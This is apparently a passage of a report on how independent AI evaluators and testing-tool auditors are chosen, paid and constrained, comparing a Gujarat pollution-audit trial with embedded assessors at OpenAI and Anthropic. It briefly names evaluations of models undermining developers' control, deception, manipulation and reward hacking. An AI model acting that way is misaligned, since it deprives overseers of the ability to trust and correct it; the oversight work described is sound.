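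ISO/IEC 17025, a general international standard for testing laboratories, requires them to validate methods they have developed themselves and, where possible, to compare their results with other laboratories'. For scanners, an organiser could send ten laboratories the same assistant, altered to contain a flaw, and see which ones find it. ISO/IEC 42001 is less relevant because it covers how an organisation manages AI, and a toolmaker could be certified under it and still sell a scanner that finds very little.

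The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. This duty does not extend to the makers of those tools. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, developers should also make their evaluations valid and reproducible and, in many cases, use independent outside evaluators.

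None of these documents sets a minimum detection rate for scanners or requires toolmakers to publish their scanners' rates. Official guidance on reporting also has gaps. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined in early 2025, eight required or recommended disclosing how the client chose and paid the evaluators. Only two did so for the evaluators' access and resources, one of them being the EU's rules, including a draft of the code.

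### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence that payment affects audits comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could lose the next contract.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half kept the old audit system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

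Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing the highest figure that would pass. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the plants that polluted most made the largest cuts.

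The trial is strong evidence that the terms of an audit can change its findings, because the researchers assigned the terms at random. But they changed several terms together, so the overall result can't show whether the random assignment of auditors, the central fund or the repeat measurements had the largest effect. The auditors also reported to a regulator that could penalise the plants, whereas a shop that scans its own assistant usually reports to nobody.

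Under a similar scheme for scanners, toolmakers would pay into a fund that would assign each tool to a laboratory at random, and a second laboratory would repeat some of the tests. The repeats would be harder to design than in Gujarat, where both teams could measure the same chimney. Two honest laboratories might disagree about a scanner if they tested it on assistants with different planted flaws, so the second would need to use some of the same altered assistants as the first.

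### Assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2026, the two companies began letting outside assessors work on their premises. They had used outside testers before, but on tighter terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that require assessors to get the company's written approval before they publish. OpenAI also offered to pay all its assessors and promised that payment would never depend on their results. That removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but a company can still decide not to rehire a critical assessor.

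Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets stricter conditions for independence, including that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR now has "employee-like" access at Anthropic, with six staff on site, and that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic can still require METR to remove sensitive information.

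In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The terms therefore allowed METR to disagree publicly with Anthropic, but readers could not check much of the evidence behind the acceleration assessment.

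In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The table compares two of these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Employee-like, with six staff | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
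| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, under set rules | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected tests and a handful of models, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

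Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits essential.

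*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often accept such delays because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. A delay does more harm if the company releases the model in the meantime. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

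Critics say that these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo itself considers the access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

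Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent even with better access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. These ties did not stop METR from criticising Anthropic in the disagreement over the July models, but it is unclear whether METR would have gone further without them.

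The Gujarat trial suggests another weakness, since its researchers stopped plants from choosing their auditors as well as from paying them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and other practical costs. But OpenAI chose Transluce, must approve each member of its team, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce does plan to publish which requests OpenAI declined, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report.

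Most of this work is about models and company practices, but some of it is about the tests themselves. In 2025, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method for estimating how dangerous its open model gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for harmful purposes. OpenAI says it changed the method in response to their comments, and recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. METR's work at OpenAI includes searching for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.

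Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the closest thing to an audit of a testing tool. Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). They will have transcripts from earlier test runs and can apply some of their own tests to the same models, so they may find failures that OpenAI's tests missed. But the shop cannot download OpenAI's internal tests, and a good report on them would not show whether Promptfoo can find a leaked address.
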